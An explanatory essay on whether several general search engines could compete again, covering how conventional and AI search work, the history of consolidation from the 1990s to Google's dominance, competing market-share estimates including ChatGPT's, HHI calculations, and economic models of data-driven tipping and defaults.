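# Will Many Search Engines Compete Again? Market Structure, Diversity of Information and Governance

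## What does a search engine consist of, and how did many become few?

A general search engine answers queries on any subject from the whole web, unlike one limited to shopping, travel or a single site. In the late 1990s people chose among half a dozen or more, but for two decades Google has handled about nine in ten web searches in most countries. Since about 2023 people have again had an alternative in services that use a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, to read web pages and write an answer. American court orders and European regulation are meant to widen the choice further. Whether several general search providers could compete again depends partly on what counts as a provider, because a search engine combines separate operations and few of the companies that offer search under their own names carry out all of them.

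### One query through a conventional engine

Google's guide for website owners uses the example query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". Most of the work of answering it happens before anyone types it. A program called a crawler downloads pages from a starting list of websites, then follows the links on them to further pages. It never finishes, because old pages change and new ones appear. The search engine stores the pages in a searchable index, which, like the index of a book, lists where each word occurs. No index holds everything. Google keeps hundreds of billions of the trillions of possible sources, and a page on dandelions that is missing from the index cannot appear in the results, however good it is.

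The engine first interprets the query by correcting the spelling, adding synonyms ("grass" for "lawn"), recognising words that belong together and generating terms that a useful page would probably contain. Next comes the retrieval stage, in which the engine cuts the matching pages, which may number in the millions for a common query, to some tens of thousands. It then ranks those pages by expected usefulness, working in stages because careful scoring takes more computing than rough scoring. A rough pass leaves several hundred pages, and a closer one picks the ten or so that the user will see. The engine also records which results people click and uses those records to improve later rankings.

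The plain links on a results page are "organic", meaning nobody pays for their position. The engine may also put maps, opening hours, flight prices or a panel of facts about a person or place around them. Much of that information is not on the open web, so search companies get it by contract from other firms. By 2020 Microsoft had more than 100 such partners for its engine, Bing.

Search engines also show advertisements, though about four in five Google queries bring up none because the engine detects no wish to buy anything. The lawn query might bring up some, since a maker of weedkiller might well bid in Google's auction for a link at the top of the page, labelled "Sponsored". In 2020 Google spent $11.1 billion on running its search advertising business and $8.4 billion on running the search engine. These figures exclude what it paid phone makers and browser companies to make Google the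 default, the search service a device uses unless its owner changes it.

### The same query through an AI search service

A language model could answer the lawn question from its training alone, and might do well because such advice is common. But its training data ends at a fixed date, and retraining takes weeks or months. It is also less reliable on subjects that few people have written about, where it may produce plausible but false statements. AI search services deal with these problems through grounding, which means retrieving web pages and giving them to the model as the basis for its answer.

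Google does this in AI Overviews, the summaries it has placed above some results since 2024, and in AI Mode, a later feature for longer questions. The model first writes its own search queries, a step Google calls "query fan-out". For the weedy lawn, it might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to stop them coming back. Google's ordinary ranking systems then fetch pages from its ordinary index, and the model uses them to compose an answer with links to supporting pages. Only pages that Google has indexed and could show in its normal results are eligible, but the pages behind an AI answer may differ from the top conventional results. Google also built a lighter system, FastSearch, to ground its Gemini models. It retrieves fewer documents than the full engine and returns them faster, but the results are of lower quality.

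ChatGPT works in a similar way, except that the search engine underneath may belong to someone else. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search* promises timely answers with links "without needing to visit a separate search engine". But according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the service sometimes uses other search providers, and it then typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to those providers. For business and university customers, the provider can be Bing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* adds that Microsoft receives these queries without account identifiers or IP addresses. OpenAI also warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open them.

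A conventional search engine makes one selection when it ranks pages. The model now adds a second, in which it selects which of those pages to use and what to take from each.

### Owning some layers and renting others

A company can run some of these operations itself and buy in the rest. The usual arrangement is syndication, in which one search company supplies results that another shows under its own name. DuckDuckGo, an American engine that markets itself on privacy, takes its web results and advertisements mainly from Microsoft. It builds some specialised parts of its page from its own partial index, and it decides how the page looks and what it records about its users. Yahoo has also shown Bing's results since its 2009 agreement with Microsoft. For the first five years of that deal, Yahoo kept 88% of the revenue from search advertisements on its own site, which shows how much a well-known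 name was worth to a supplier.

A new search engine can also start by renting another's system. Neeva, an ad-free subscription engine founded by a former Google executive, at first licensed Bing's system for every query. By 2022 it was answering about 60% of queries itself and leaving the rest to Bing. It closed in May 2023.

AI search adds a language model to the search engine, and companies differ in which parts they build themselves and which they get from others. In 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, had its own index but adapted models that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained. OpenAI had its own models and was still building an index. Microsoft had its own index and licensed some of its models from OpenAI. Google had its own index and its own models.

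A company that rents a search index cannot change what the index contains and gets only what the supplier chooses to sell. Google, for instance, offers grounding to other firms through its cloud business. Those customers receive information from the search results but not the ranked results themselves, a limit Google imposes to protect its intellectual property.

### How the field narrowed

In December 1993 Jonathon Fletcher released JumpStation, the first web service to combine crawling, indexing and searching. WebCrawler followed in April 1994 and let people search for any word on any page in its index. Infoseek and Lycos also date from 1994, Excite and AltaVista from 1995, HotBot from 1996, Ask Jeeves from 1997 and AlltheWeb from 1999. Yahoo, the most popular name of the period, was instead a directory of websites that people compiled by hand. FOSS Force, a news site about open-source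 software, describes the web of that time as having "a half-dozen or more search sites", with Ask Jeeves a latecomer.

These sites relied on fewer indexes than the number of names suggests. HotBot belonged to the online division of *Wired* magazine, but its results came from Inktomi, a start-up staffed by Berkeley students. Its directory listings came from LookSmart and later from a volunteer project, and for a time it also used data from Direct Hit, a company that ranked pages by what earlier searchers had clicked. When Microsoft opened MSN Search in 1998, it too rented Inktomi's index, so a user who switched from HotBot to MSN would have searched much the same documents. At the end of 2002, HotBot began letting visitors choose among four suppliers: Inktomi, Google, the Norwegian company FAST (whose own site was AlltheWeb) and Teoma.

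Google, which two Stanford students founded in 1998, had a better way of ranking. Earlier engines judged a page mostly by its own words, how often the search term occurred and where. The author of a page controls those words, so an author could climb the results by repeating them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin used links as well, on the reasoning that a link is a small recommendation by somebody else. Their method, PageRank, starts by giving every page the same score. Each page then divides its score equally among the pages it links to, so that a page with a score of 6 and three outgoing links passes 2 to each. The sum of what a page receives becomes the basis of its new score, and the calculation repeats until the scores settle. In symbols:

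PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

The sum runs over all pages q that link to page p. L(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages, and d, usually about 0.85, is the share of the score that passes along links. The rest is divided equally among all pages, which keeps a closed circle of pages from absorbing the whole score. A link from a page that many others link to counts for more than a link from an obscure one. When a short query matched thousands of pages about equally well, the engine could order them by this score, which a page's author could not raise simply by rewriting the page's text.

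Like Google, Robin Li used links to rank pages. He built his system, RankDex, in 1996, and Google's Larry Page cited his work in patents. Links could still be manipulated, and by January 2005 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft had to introduce a common tag to combat link spam.

Google owed a good deal of its spread to syndication, not only to the quality of its engine. Yahoo adopted it as its search provider around 2000, which, according to FOSS Force, is roughly when Google began to attract wide attention. Several rivals had by then stopped treating search as their main business. In 1999 Page and Brin offered their engine to Excite for $1 million, and then for $750,000, but Excite's chief executive, George Bell, refused. He later explained that Page had wanted Excite to replace its own search technology with Google's. The same year, Excite merged with a broadband company in a $6.7 billion deal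 and paid $350 million in cash, plus shares, for a maker of electronic greeting cards. The combined company was bankrupt by October 2001, and two buyers took over the Excite site that December for $10 million. The internet company Terra bought Lycos for $12.5 billion in 2000, and *$12.5 Billion to $95 million. Ouch* (Battelle, 2004) relayed early reports of a sale for $95 million. The collapse of internet shares ruined search companies whether their technology was good or poor.

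A few companies acquired what remained of the technology. Yahoo bought Inktomi in 2002 and Overture in 2003, and Overture had already bought AltaVista and AlltheWeb. Yahoo now owned three indexes that had competed with each other. It combined their technology, ran its own crawler and stopped using Google's results. In the winter of 2004–05, Microsoft replaced the results it licensed with results from its own crawler and index. For a few years, Americans could search three large indexes, owned by Google, Yahoo and Microsoft, and a smaller one owned by Ask. Under its 2009 agreement with Microsoft, Yahoo stopped crawling the web and took its results from Bing. Ask gave up its own search technology around 2010. By then Google received about 80% of American queries.

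New engines still appeared. Cuil, which former Google employees launched in 2008 with its own index, lasted until 2010. DuckDuckGo (2008) and Ecosia (2009) survived, and both relied on other companies' results. Brave, a browser company that opened its search engine in 2021, is an exception because it built its own index and by 2023 was drawing all its results from it.

The pattern was different in a few countries. Yandex, which its founders introduced in Moscow in September 1997, leads in Russia. Baidu, which Robin Li founded in 2000 using his RankDex work, leads in China. South Koreans divide their searches mainly between Google and a domestic company, Naver.

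Two old search engines closed in 2026. IAC shut down Ask.com on May 1 along with the rest of its search business, according to the company's *A Farewell to Ask.com* (2026). Excite, which IAC had also come to own, went offline in August without an announcement. Ask had not developed its own search technology for some fifteen years, and Excite was showing results from an outside supplier. Fox Business' *Popular 1990s internet search giant shuts down* treats the end of Ask as the latest contraction of a market that a few large companies dominate. That is right as a count of names, but the contraction that removed indexes took place between 2002 and 2010.

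### Three meanings of "many search engines"

"Many search engines" can mean many brands. There were many in the late 1990s, and there are many today if we count every service that shows Bing's results under its own name. A choice of brands has some value to users, who may care about privacy, price or how many advertisements they see.

"Many search engines" can also mean many companies that rank results. An AI search service that sends queries to Bing may crawl nothing itself, but it uses its own criteria to choose which of the returned pages to cite. Two such services can give quite different answers from the same pages.

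The most demanding meaning of "many search engines" is many indexes, and the number of brands is a poor guide to the number of indexes. At the end of 2002, HotBot alone drew on four indexes, whereas Bing and Yahoo now share one. If Bing's crawler has missed a page about weeds, someone who switches to Yahoo will not find it there either.

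## How concentrated is search today?

Market-share figures count search services by the name the user sees, so Yahoo is listed separately from Bing even though Bing supplies its results. By the usual count, Google handles about 90% of the world's searches, about the same share as in 2010. Counts that include chatbots put its share lower, in some cases near 70%, but they differ in what they count as a search. Google and OpenAI seldom publish the query totals needed to resolve the difference.

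### Clicks that arrive from search engines

The 90% comes from Statcounter, a web analytics company whose tracking code runs on more than a million websites. The company records a "search engine referral" each time somebody clicks a search result and lands on one of those sites, as its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. In September 2026 Google had 89.94% of these referrals and Bing had 5.29%, its highest monthly share in the series, according to *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)*, a compilation of Statcounter's data. Yahoo and Yandex had a little over 1.3% each, and DuckDuckGo and Baidu had less than 1% each. Google's yearly average has stayed between 89.81% and 92.63% since 2010.

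Google's share of search in the United States averaged 85.39% from January to September 2026, and Bing's averaged 9.53%. Google's share was down from 88.57% in 2023 but higher than in 2013 and 2014, when it was about 80% and Yahoo still had more than 8%. By this measure, the American market is more concentrated now than it was then.

Most searches now end without a click, so a count of clicks leaves them out. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis of early 2026 traffic data in which as many as 68% of American Google searches led to no click to a website. AI summaries are part of the reason. When the Pew Research Center followed almost 70,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of the searches that showed a summary and on 15% of those that did not. If Google shows more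 summaries than Bing does, Google's share of clicks can fall while its share of searches stays the same. Bing's record month is therefore weak evidence that people have switched.

Chatbots hardly register in Statcounter's count. The company could attribute less than 0.01% of visits to Bing's chatbot, and it points out that people who already have an answer from a chatbot have less reason to click. Cloudflare's *Search Engine Referral Report for 2025 Q4* describes a second count, which uses the line in a browser's request that names the page the visitor came from. Cloudflare carries traffic for about 25 million websites and other internet properties, so its sample is different, but it too records only searches that end in a click.

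The worldwide figure also underrepresents China. Statcounter does not weight countries by population, and in July 2022 China accounted for about 4% of the page views in its sample (213 million of 5.3 billion), half as many as Turkey. Google has not run a search service in mainland China since 2010, and Baidu competes there with Bing and domestic engines such as Sogou. If China made up a fifth of the total, roughly its share of the world's internet users, Google's worldwide share would be closer to 75% than 90%.

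In May 2026, Google introduced a search box that expands for longer questions and accepts pictures, videos and files. EMARKETER's *Google seeks to reinvent search as AI competition intensifies with OpenAI* calls this the search box's biggest redesign in 25 years. If the change led any users to switch to DuckDuckGo, they were too few to alter the referral figures much. DuckDuckGo's share of referrals in September was 0.74%, slightly above its average for the year so far (0.71%) and below its 2025 average (0.83%).

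### Browsing panels

Datos, owned by the marketing-software firm Semrush, records the browsing of tens of millions of desktop users in the United States, the European Union and Britain. Its data include searches that end without a click. Even with these included, Google has more than 90% of desktop searches on conventional engines, according to Anicca's *The State of Search in 2025*. Bing reaches about 20% of the same users, so many people who use Bing must do most of their searching on Google.

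Google's share of search depends on which sites are counted. SparkToro, an American audience-research company, asked why Instagram, YouTube and Amazon should not count as search if ChatGPT does. It used the Datos panel to count searches on 41 sites, including shops, social networks and AI tools. PPC Land (2026) reported that, by this count, Google had 73.7% of American desktop searches in the last quarter of 2025. Its share is some 17 points lower because the definition of search is broader, not because people changed their habits.

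AI tools made up 0.77% of desktop activity in this panel in late 2025, up from 0.42%, while conventional search engines had about 10%, PPC Land reported. The AI share was still under 2% in the first quarter of 2026. These desktop figures leave out phones, where much of the use of chatbots takes place. *AI Now Commands 56% Of Search Volume Worldwide, Study Finds* (2026) puts 83% of AI use in mobile apps and concludes that earlier web-only estimates were four to five times too low.

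The 56% in that title is based on 45 billion AI sessions a month, and a session is a visit during which someone may be writing an essay or fixing code. Only 52% of the prompts asked for information or advice. The 56% also cannot be a share of queries, because Google alone handles more than 400 billion searches a month, based on its early 2025 statement that it receives five trillion a year.

### OpenAI's one fifth

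Adam Fry, the head of ChatGPT's consumer product, said at an OpenAI dinner in New York on November 2, 2026, that ChatGPT's volume of "search-like queries" was about one fifth of Google's. That would make ChatGPT more than three times the size of Bing. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's*, points out that Fry did not give a figure for Google, a time period or a region.

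Fry's definition of a search also varies between reports. In Ehsan's account, it is roughly anything people would once have used a conventional search engine for. In the interview quoted in Schwartz's *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026), it is any question for which ChatGPT goes to the web. *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of an article in The Verge, gives a narrower definition: a query counts if it triggers a web search, but requests to define a term or explain a simple procedure do not. Asking how to boil an egg is therefore a search under the first definition but not the third. Counting web searches can also inflate the total, since ChatGPT often searches when the user has not asked it to.

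For the claim to be right, ChatGPT would have to run about 2.7 billion web searches a day, a fifth of Google's 13.7 billion (five trillion a year). In February 2026 it searched the web on 34.5% of queries, according to Semrush data that MediaPost reported. At that rate it would need about 7.9 billion prompts a day, more than three times the 2.5 billion it received in July 2025. But the rate ranged from 15% to 66.3% of sessions during the study, and at the top of that range about 4.1 billion prompts a day would be enough. So the claim could be right, but only if people now send ChatGPT far more prompts than in mid-2025. Google's volume has also grown since early 2025, which increases the number of prompts required.

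One outside estimate is higher than OpenAI's. *AI Now Commands 56% Of Search Volume Worldwide, Study Finds* gives ChatGPT 20% of search traffic and Google 71%, which would make ChatGPT more than a quarter of Google's size, but it measures AI use in sessions rather than queries. Other analysts' estimates are lower. Stox, in *ChatGPT Has 12% of Google's Search Volume*, started from the 2.5 billion daily prompts of July 2025, which equal 18% of Google's searches. He classed 65% of ChatGPT's use as search, which reduces the figure to about 12%. The marketing company seoClarity arrived at 7.5%. Search Engine Land's *Google is still 210x bigger than ChatGPT in search* reported that Rand Fishkin, SparkToro's chief executive, counted 66 million search-like prompts a day.

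| Estimate | What it counts | Ratio to Google's searches |
|---|---|---|
| Fry, November 2026 | Questions on which ChatGPT searches the web | about 20% |
| All prompts, July 2025 | Every prompt, including writing and coding | 18% |
| Stox, February 2026 | The 65% of use that he classes as search | 12% |
| Fishkin, 2025 data | 66 million "search-like" prompts a day | 0.5% |

Fishkin's number is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. He discounts ChatGPT's growth partly because, he says, much of it came from companies whose software sends prompts automatically. But OpenAI's study of 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, summarised in deBanked's *People Are Using AI as a Replacement for Search*, classed 21.3% of use as seeking information and another 28.3% as practical guidance. If those shares held for all 2.5 billion prompts, information-seeking alone would equal about 4%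 of Google's volume, and the two together about 9%. Automated prompts would have to make up most of the total to bring the ratio down to half a per cent. A range of 4% to 12% seems fair for mid-2025. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparable estimate for November 2026.

User counts are also inconclusive. Fry said that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in two months, though Ehsan notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already given the higher number on September 29. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. A monthly count includes people who open an app only once a month, most of whom would be missing from any given weekly count, so the gap between the two services is wider than the difference between these figures. In February, however, Nolan (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's market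 share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* that Gemini was catching up in both app and web use.

Revenue is far more concentrated than queries. Google's "Search and other" revenue was $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Fry put ChatGPT's advertising revenue at more than $1 billion a year, which is less than half of one per cent of Google's annual rate unless the true figure is well above $1 billion.

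### Putting a number on concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) squares each company's percentage share of a market and adds up the squares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and ten equal companies score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Under American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

Rounding Statcounter's figures gives Google 90%, Bing 5% and five other engines 1% each:

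HHI = 90² + 5² + 5 × 1² = 8,100 + 25 + 5 = 8,130

Nearly all of that total comes from Google, because squaring gives so much weight to the largest share. Dividing Bing's 5% equally among five new engines would lower the total by only 20 points.

Suppose that ChatGPT belongs in the same market and handles one fifth of Google's volume. It then adds 18 units to the original 100, and dividing every company's units by 1.18 gives Google 76.3%, ChatGPT 15.3%, Bing 4.2% and the other five 0.85% each:

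HHI = 76.3² + 15.3² + 4.2² + 5 × 0.85² ≈ 6,070

That is a large fall, though the HHI would still be more than three times the threshold. But the example combines shares of clicks (the 90 and the 5) with a ratio of queries (OpenAI's fifth). Stox found that Google sends websites 190 times as much traffic as ChatGPT does. If every share were measured in clicks, ChatGPT would have about half a per cent of the market and the HHI would be about 8,050. With his 12% estimate for queries, the HHI would be about 6,720.

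The lower figures also make search look less concentrated than it is because they count questions put to ChatGPT but not those put to Gemini, which would increase Google's share. They also treat ChatGPT and Bing as separate, although ChatGPT gets some of its results from Bing.

If ChatGPT matched Google in volume and every other company stayed the same size, the HHI would still be high, at about 4,500. It can fall below 1,800 only if there are at least six companies, because five of equal size give an HHI of 2,000.

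### Have searches moved to chatbots?

Adding ChatGPT to the index assumes that a prompt can replace a web search. Nicolas Padilla, Tai Lam, Anja Lambrecht and Brett Hollenbeck tested this assumption on individuals, in a working paper that UCLA Anderson Review describes. They used the desktop browsing records of more than a million Americans from 2022 and 2023 to identify 2,041 people who adopted ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Google's Bard, defined as visiting one at least weekly for three weeks in a row. They compared these adopters with people who had not yet started.

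For about five months the new users searched as much as before. Then their use of conventional engines began to fall, eventually to 21.7% below its earlier average. Searches containing words such as "how", "what" and "why" dropped sharply, while searches for website names held steady. The researchers suggest that people spent the first months learning which questions a chatbot could handle.

This is good evidence that some searches moved, but weaker evidence of how many would move today, because the chatbots of 2023 were much less accurate and the people who adopted them in the first year were unusual. Data from a panel of desktop computers also cannot show whether someone gave up a search or made it on a phone instead.

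Fry describes a later shift in the same direction. According to Velasco (2026), in *ChatGPT Comes For Google's Lunch Money With 20% Search Volume Claim*, ChatGPT was mainly useful for writing and coding when it lacked current information. Now that it can search the web, people also ask it about money and health, and use it to look up people and places.

Google's total number of queries has nevertheless not fallen. On October 28, 2026, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that queries were growing faster, year over year, than at any time in the past five years. According to Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, he credited AI features and said that queries in AI Mode were about three times as long as traditional ones. Growth in queries may overstate growth in needs met, because a conversation with AI Mode can include several follow-up questions where one search used to be enough.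 Search revenue has lagged behind queries, rising 12% in that quarter after 19% and 17% in the two before, and Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said that AI Mode earned less.

Google can lose share to chatbots even as its number of searches grows, if people now ask more questions altogether. *AI Now Commands 56% Of Search Volume Worldwide, Study Finds* reports that Google's share fell from 89% in 2023 to 71% in late 2025, while total volume, including AI, grew by 26%. If both changes cover the same period, Google's volume stayed almost level. With the 2023 total set at 100, Google had 89 in 2023 and 71% of 126, or about 89, in late 2025. On those figures, chatbots took nearly all of the growth and little of Google's existing volume.

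Newer data suggests that Google is not losing question searches, where one would expect it to. Informational searches, in which someone wants to learn something rather than reach a particular site, rose from 59.69% of American searches in the second quarter of 2025 to 65.12% a year later, Search Engine Journal reported, with a similar rise in Europe. These are shares, so part of the change could come from a fall in other kinds of search. The article also suggests that people who research a topic in a chatbot may search Google afterwards. Another likely explanation is that Google now answers such questions itself. AI Overviews appear on 57.9% of question queries, so a person who might have gone to ChatGPT in 2023 can get a written answer without leaving Google. That person no longer uses conventional results but still uses Google, so the market is no less concentrated.

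Most people seem to use both conventional search engines and AI tools. Search Engine Roundtable's *Sparktoro Research* reports that 95% of Americans use a conventional search engine every month and that 86% are heavy users. Fishkin concludes that the contest between AI and search is largely a media invention. His data don't fully support that conclusion, because someone who has moved half of their questions to ChatGPT can still use Google frequently. The figures rule out a mass departure from search engines, but two services can each have most of the population as users while one handles several times as many queries as the other.

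## Why has search tended towards one dominant provider?

Switching to another search engine is free and takes a few seconds, yet Google's share of search referrals has barely moved since 2010. Economists attribute this to four forces. First, a search company has to pay to crawl and index the web however few users it has. Second, it learns from past searches how to answer later ones. Third, most people keep the search engine that came with their browser. Fourth, advertising revenue grows with the number of users, so the largest company can pay the most to be the browser's default. Economists disagree about how much search data matters compared with habit, though few people deny that all four forces exist. The answer affects how to help newcomers, because one that lacks data needs different help from one that people have never tried.

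### The cost of an index

In an advocacy paper on Google's market power, Omidyar Network (2020) put the company's index at 500 to 600 billion pages. To match it, a newcomer must download and store about as many pages before answering its first query, then keep them up to date. Suppose, for illustration, that this costs $1 billion a year. Google, with five trillion searches a year, would pay 20 cents per thousand searches. A rival with one eighteenth of that volume, roughly Bing's position in Statcounter's worldwide count, would pay $3.60 per thousand.

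Syndication spreads the cost of an index over several brands, which is one reason Yahoo and DuckDuckGo rent from Microsoft. This cost explains why there are few indexes. It doesn't explain why Microsoft's, the second-largest, has so few users, because Microsoft has run it for more than twenty years and can easily afford it. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, treat both indexes and algorithms as things a company can improve by spending money. But a company gets records of what people clicked mostly by having users.

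### Learning from past searches

Search engines can use clicks to improve their rankings. If most people who ask about a weedy lawn skip the first result and click the third, the engine can move the third page up so that the next person finds it sooner. This works well for questions that many people ask, but there may be no clicks to learn from for a long-tail query, one that few people type. Small engines have this problem far more often than large ones. If ten people on a large engine have clicked a page after a particular query, an engine with a tenth of the data would have about one such click on average, and an engine with a hundredth would usually have none.

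Long-tail queries make up a large part of search, though estimates of their share vary. Klein and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small search engine based in Munich, which sorted a week of German queries from April 2020 by frequency. The top 0.2% of queries averaged 72 searches each and produced 11% of the traffic. The least popular 95% averaged little more than one search each but produced 74%. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used a year of Bing's records and found that about 39% of searches were for queries typed fewer than 100 times. Much of the gap must come from the samples, since almost any query looks rare in one week of a small company's records. A larger company has the advantage of seeing the same queries more often, so one that Cliqz saw once may be routine at Google.

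Small engines have some ways around the problem. Cliqz's algorithm recognised similar queries and pooled their clicks, so results for a rare wording of a common question still benefited from earlier searches. The company also collected anonymised queries and clicks through its browser and a Firefox extension, including from searches on Google or Bing, but only from people who had installed its software.

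Large engines have a further advantage if they can follow the same person from one search to the next. Using Yahoo's records, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) found in *Complementarities in learning from data* that an engine learns faster from a given number of searches for a keyword when it knows more about each searcher. A study that counts only searches may therefore understate what a large engine gains from its size.

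### Defaults and the advertising that pays for them

In Allcott and colleagues' sample, 56% of Google users and 53% of Bing users said they used their search engine because it was the browser's default. Google pays about $26 billion a year for default positions in browsers and on Android phones, roughly three times what it spent running the search engine in 2020.

To a search company, being a browser's default is worth the advertising revenue from the searches it brings. Suppose, using invented figures, that a default brings ten billion searches a year, and that one company earns 5 cents on each search while another earns 3 cents. The second company can offer at most $300 million a year. The first can outbid it by a dollar and keep almost $200 million. Google has some reasons to expect more revenue from each search, including better information about the person searching. Omidyar Network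 considers the location data that Google collects through Android, Maps and other apps a key barrier to entry in advertising.

Defaults and learning can also strengthen each other. *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2024) models two search companies that earn all their revenue from advertisers. In this model, even a default that is easy to change can have a large effect, because the searches it diverts help to improve the engine that receives them but not its rival.

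In most markets a weaker product can survive by being cheaper, but search engines already charge nothing. Microsoft's nearest equivalent to a price cut is a rewards scheme that pays Bing users up to $10 a month. Telang, Rajan and Mukhopadhyay, in *The Market Structure for Internet Search Engines*, thought weaker engines could still survive because the quality of results varies by chance, and someone disappointed by one engine can try another for free. Pollock, in *Is Google the Next Microsoft?*, expected the already high concentration to continue, and so far it has. Allcott and colleagues found that the Google users they studied made about 98% of their searches on Google. They had deliberately chosen people with one usual engine, so the figure for all users will be somewhat lower, but trying a second engine after a bad result does not seem to be common.

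### From a small lead to a monopoly

Argenton and Prüfer (2012), in *Search engine competition with network externalities*, used the learning effect to build a theory of why one company ends up with nearly the whole market. In their account, the quality of results depends on the algorithm and on the company's data on earlier users' clicks. If two engines have equally good algorithms but one has slightly more users, that engine collects more clicks, so its results improve faster. If people prefer better results, some of the rival's users switch, and the larger engine collects their future clicks too. The gap in data widens, then the gap in quality, and more users leave. This is tipping, the process by which a market with self-reinforcing advantages ends up with one dominant firm.

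People who use the same search engine have no contact with each other, but each of them gets better results because of what the others have clicked on. Economists call this an indirect network externality. The benefit is direct in a telephone network, where subscribers can call each other.

Argenton and Prüfer found that their model fitted how market shares had changed since 2003. IamExpat's *Near-monopoly search engine Google stagnates innovation*, a news report on their study, put Google's American share in 2003 at 35%, only slightly above Yahoo's. The good fit is limited evidence for the model, because a company with a better algorithm would also have pulled ahead. Prüfer acknowledged, "We do not know whether Google's algorithm is better than its competitors".

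To find out, the two economists proposed requiring search engines to share their data on previous searches. Companies would then compete on their algorithms alone, and the economists expected this "competitive oligopoly" to bring more innovation and better results. Google would also receive its rivals' data, but would gain less from the exchange than they would.

Their model was static, so it could not show whether a leader that had to share its data would go on investing. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, built a dynamic one. Two firms take turns to improve their products. If Δ is the first firm's lead in quality, its share of users is

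D₁ = (1 + Δ)/2

for any lead between −1 and 1, and the second firm has the rest. Beyond those limits one firm has everybody. Improving quality by an amount x costs a firm

c = γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is the share of users it had in the previous round, γ measures how hard it is to improve at all, and α measures how much user data helps. The second term is larger for the firm with fewer users.

This example uses illustrative values of 0.5 for α and 1 for γ, and gives the first firm 60% of users. An improvement of 0.1 costs that firm 0.005 + 0.020 = 0.025 and its rival 0.005 + 0.030 = 0.035, which is 40% more. The larger firm therefore improves more when its turn comes, attracts more users, and finds the next improvement even cheaper.

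The market can stay competitive only if the firms start out almost equal. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that the starting gaps from which both firms keep some users in every one of T rounds lie in an interval shorter than

2/(1 + α/(2γ))^(T/2)

With the values above, the interval is shorter than 0.22 after 20 rounds and about 0.02 after 40, compared with a length of 2 for the whole range of gaps, from −1 to 1. Once the market has tipped, the loser stops investing because the leader could match any improvement at lower cost. The leader knows this, so it has little reason to invest either.

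If search firms share their user data, they face the same cost of improvement, which removes the mechanism that pushes the market towards one provider. One firm may still win because it has the better algorithm. Data sharing could raise or lower welfare, but Prüfer and Schottmüller think a gain is likely where user data matters a great deal.

Their result depends on quality having no upper limit. If there were a limit, as they acknowledge, the laggard would catch up once the leader came close to it. Some queries clearly have one, since somebody who types "facebook.com" wants a single page that any engine can supply. The tipping argument is therefore more convincing for rare and difficult queries than for common ones. It also depends on people noticing differences in quality and acting on them.

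In an early test, Chiou and Tucker found no loss of accuracy when search engines kept their logs for a shorter time, which seemed to count against the theory. Prüfer and Schottmüller answer that the change made individual users harder to identify but left Yahoo's total stock of clicks as large as before, and the total is what matters in their model. Their answer is reasonable, but it also means that we can learn little from the test about an engine that never had the clicks.

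### How steep is the learning curve?

The value of extra data depends on how soon its benefits run out. Suppose that the share of queries an engine answers badly falls with n, the number of past searches it has learned from:

error rate = a × n^(−b)

Here a sets the overall level of the curve and b sets its steepness. An engine with one eighteenth of a larger engine's data makes 18^b times as many errors, whatever the value of a. With illustrative values of b, the smaller engine makes about 16% more errors at 0.05 and about 54% more at 0.15. Full access to the larger engine's data would remove about 13% of the smaller one's errors in the first case and 35% in the second.

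The same curve shows why data sharing can have a cost. Bruegel's *What should be done about Google’s quasi-monopoly in search?*, a 2023 review by the Brussels think tank, considers rules under which only the largest engine has to share, as in the European Union's Digital Markets Act. If such rules work, users move to smaller engines, and the largest one no longer sees their clicks. Were it to lose half its data, its errors would rise by about 4% with b at 0.05 and 11% with b at 0.15. The steeper the curve, the more the rivals gain from shared data and the more the leader's remaining users lose. Bruegel's remedy is for engines of every size to share with each other, so that all of them can learn from all searches. It also wants people to be able to take their own search history to a competing engine. (The review expects language models to weaken the whole effect, since they learn from text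 before anyone uses them.)

Most attempts to measure the curve use the click-through rate, the percentage of searches on which people click the top result. Common queries are often easy for any engine to answer, so a simple comparison would overstate the benefit of more data. In *Scale Effects in Web Search*, He, Kannan and colleagues (2017) addressed this by using records from two large engines to follow queries that had not appeared before. As a query went from 300 searches to 1,900, its click-through rate rose by about 2 percentage points. In Schäfer and Sapi's Yahoo data, going from one search to 5,000 added 3 to 5 points. That averages about 0.75 points per doubling of the data in the first study and 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. In both studies, the gains shrink as searches accumulate.

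For a year, Allcott and colleagues followed 43,991 queries that were new to Bing. They counted only the change in clicks that came from Bing putting a different page at the top, because the people searching could also change over time. For example, people who look up a news event on the first day may click more readily than those who check a date a month later. Each doubling of searches raised the click-through rate by about the same small amount. They estimate that Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if it had Google's data as well as its own. This estimate requires projecting from new queries to much more popular ones, and they call it more speculative than the rest of their work.

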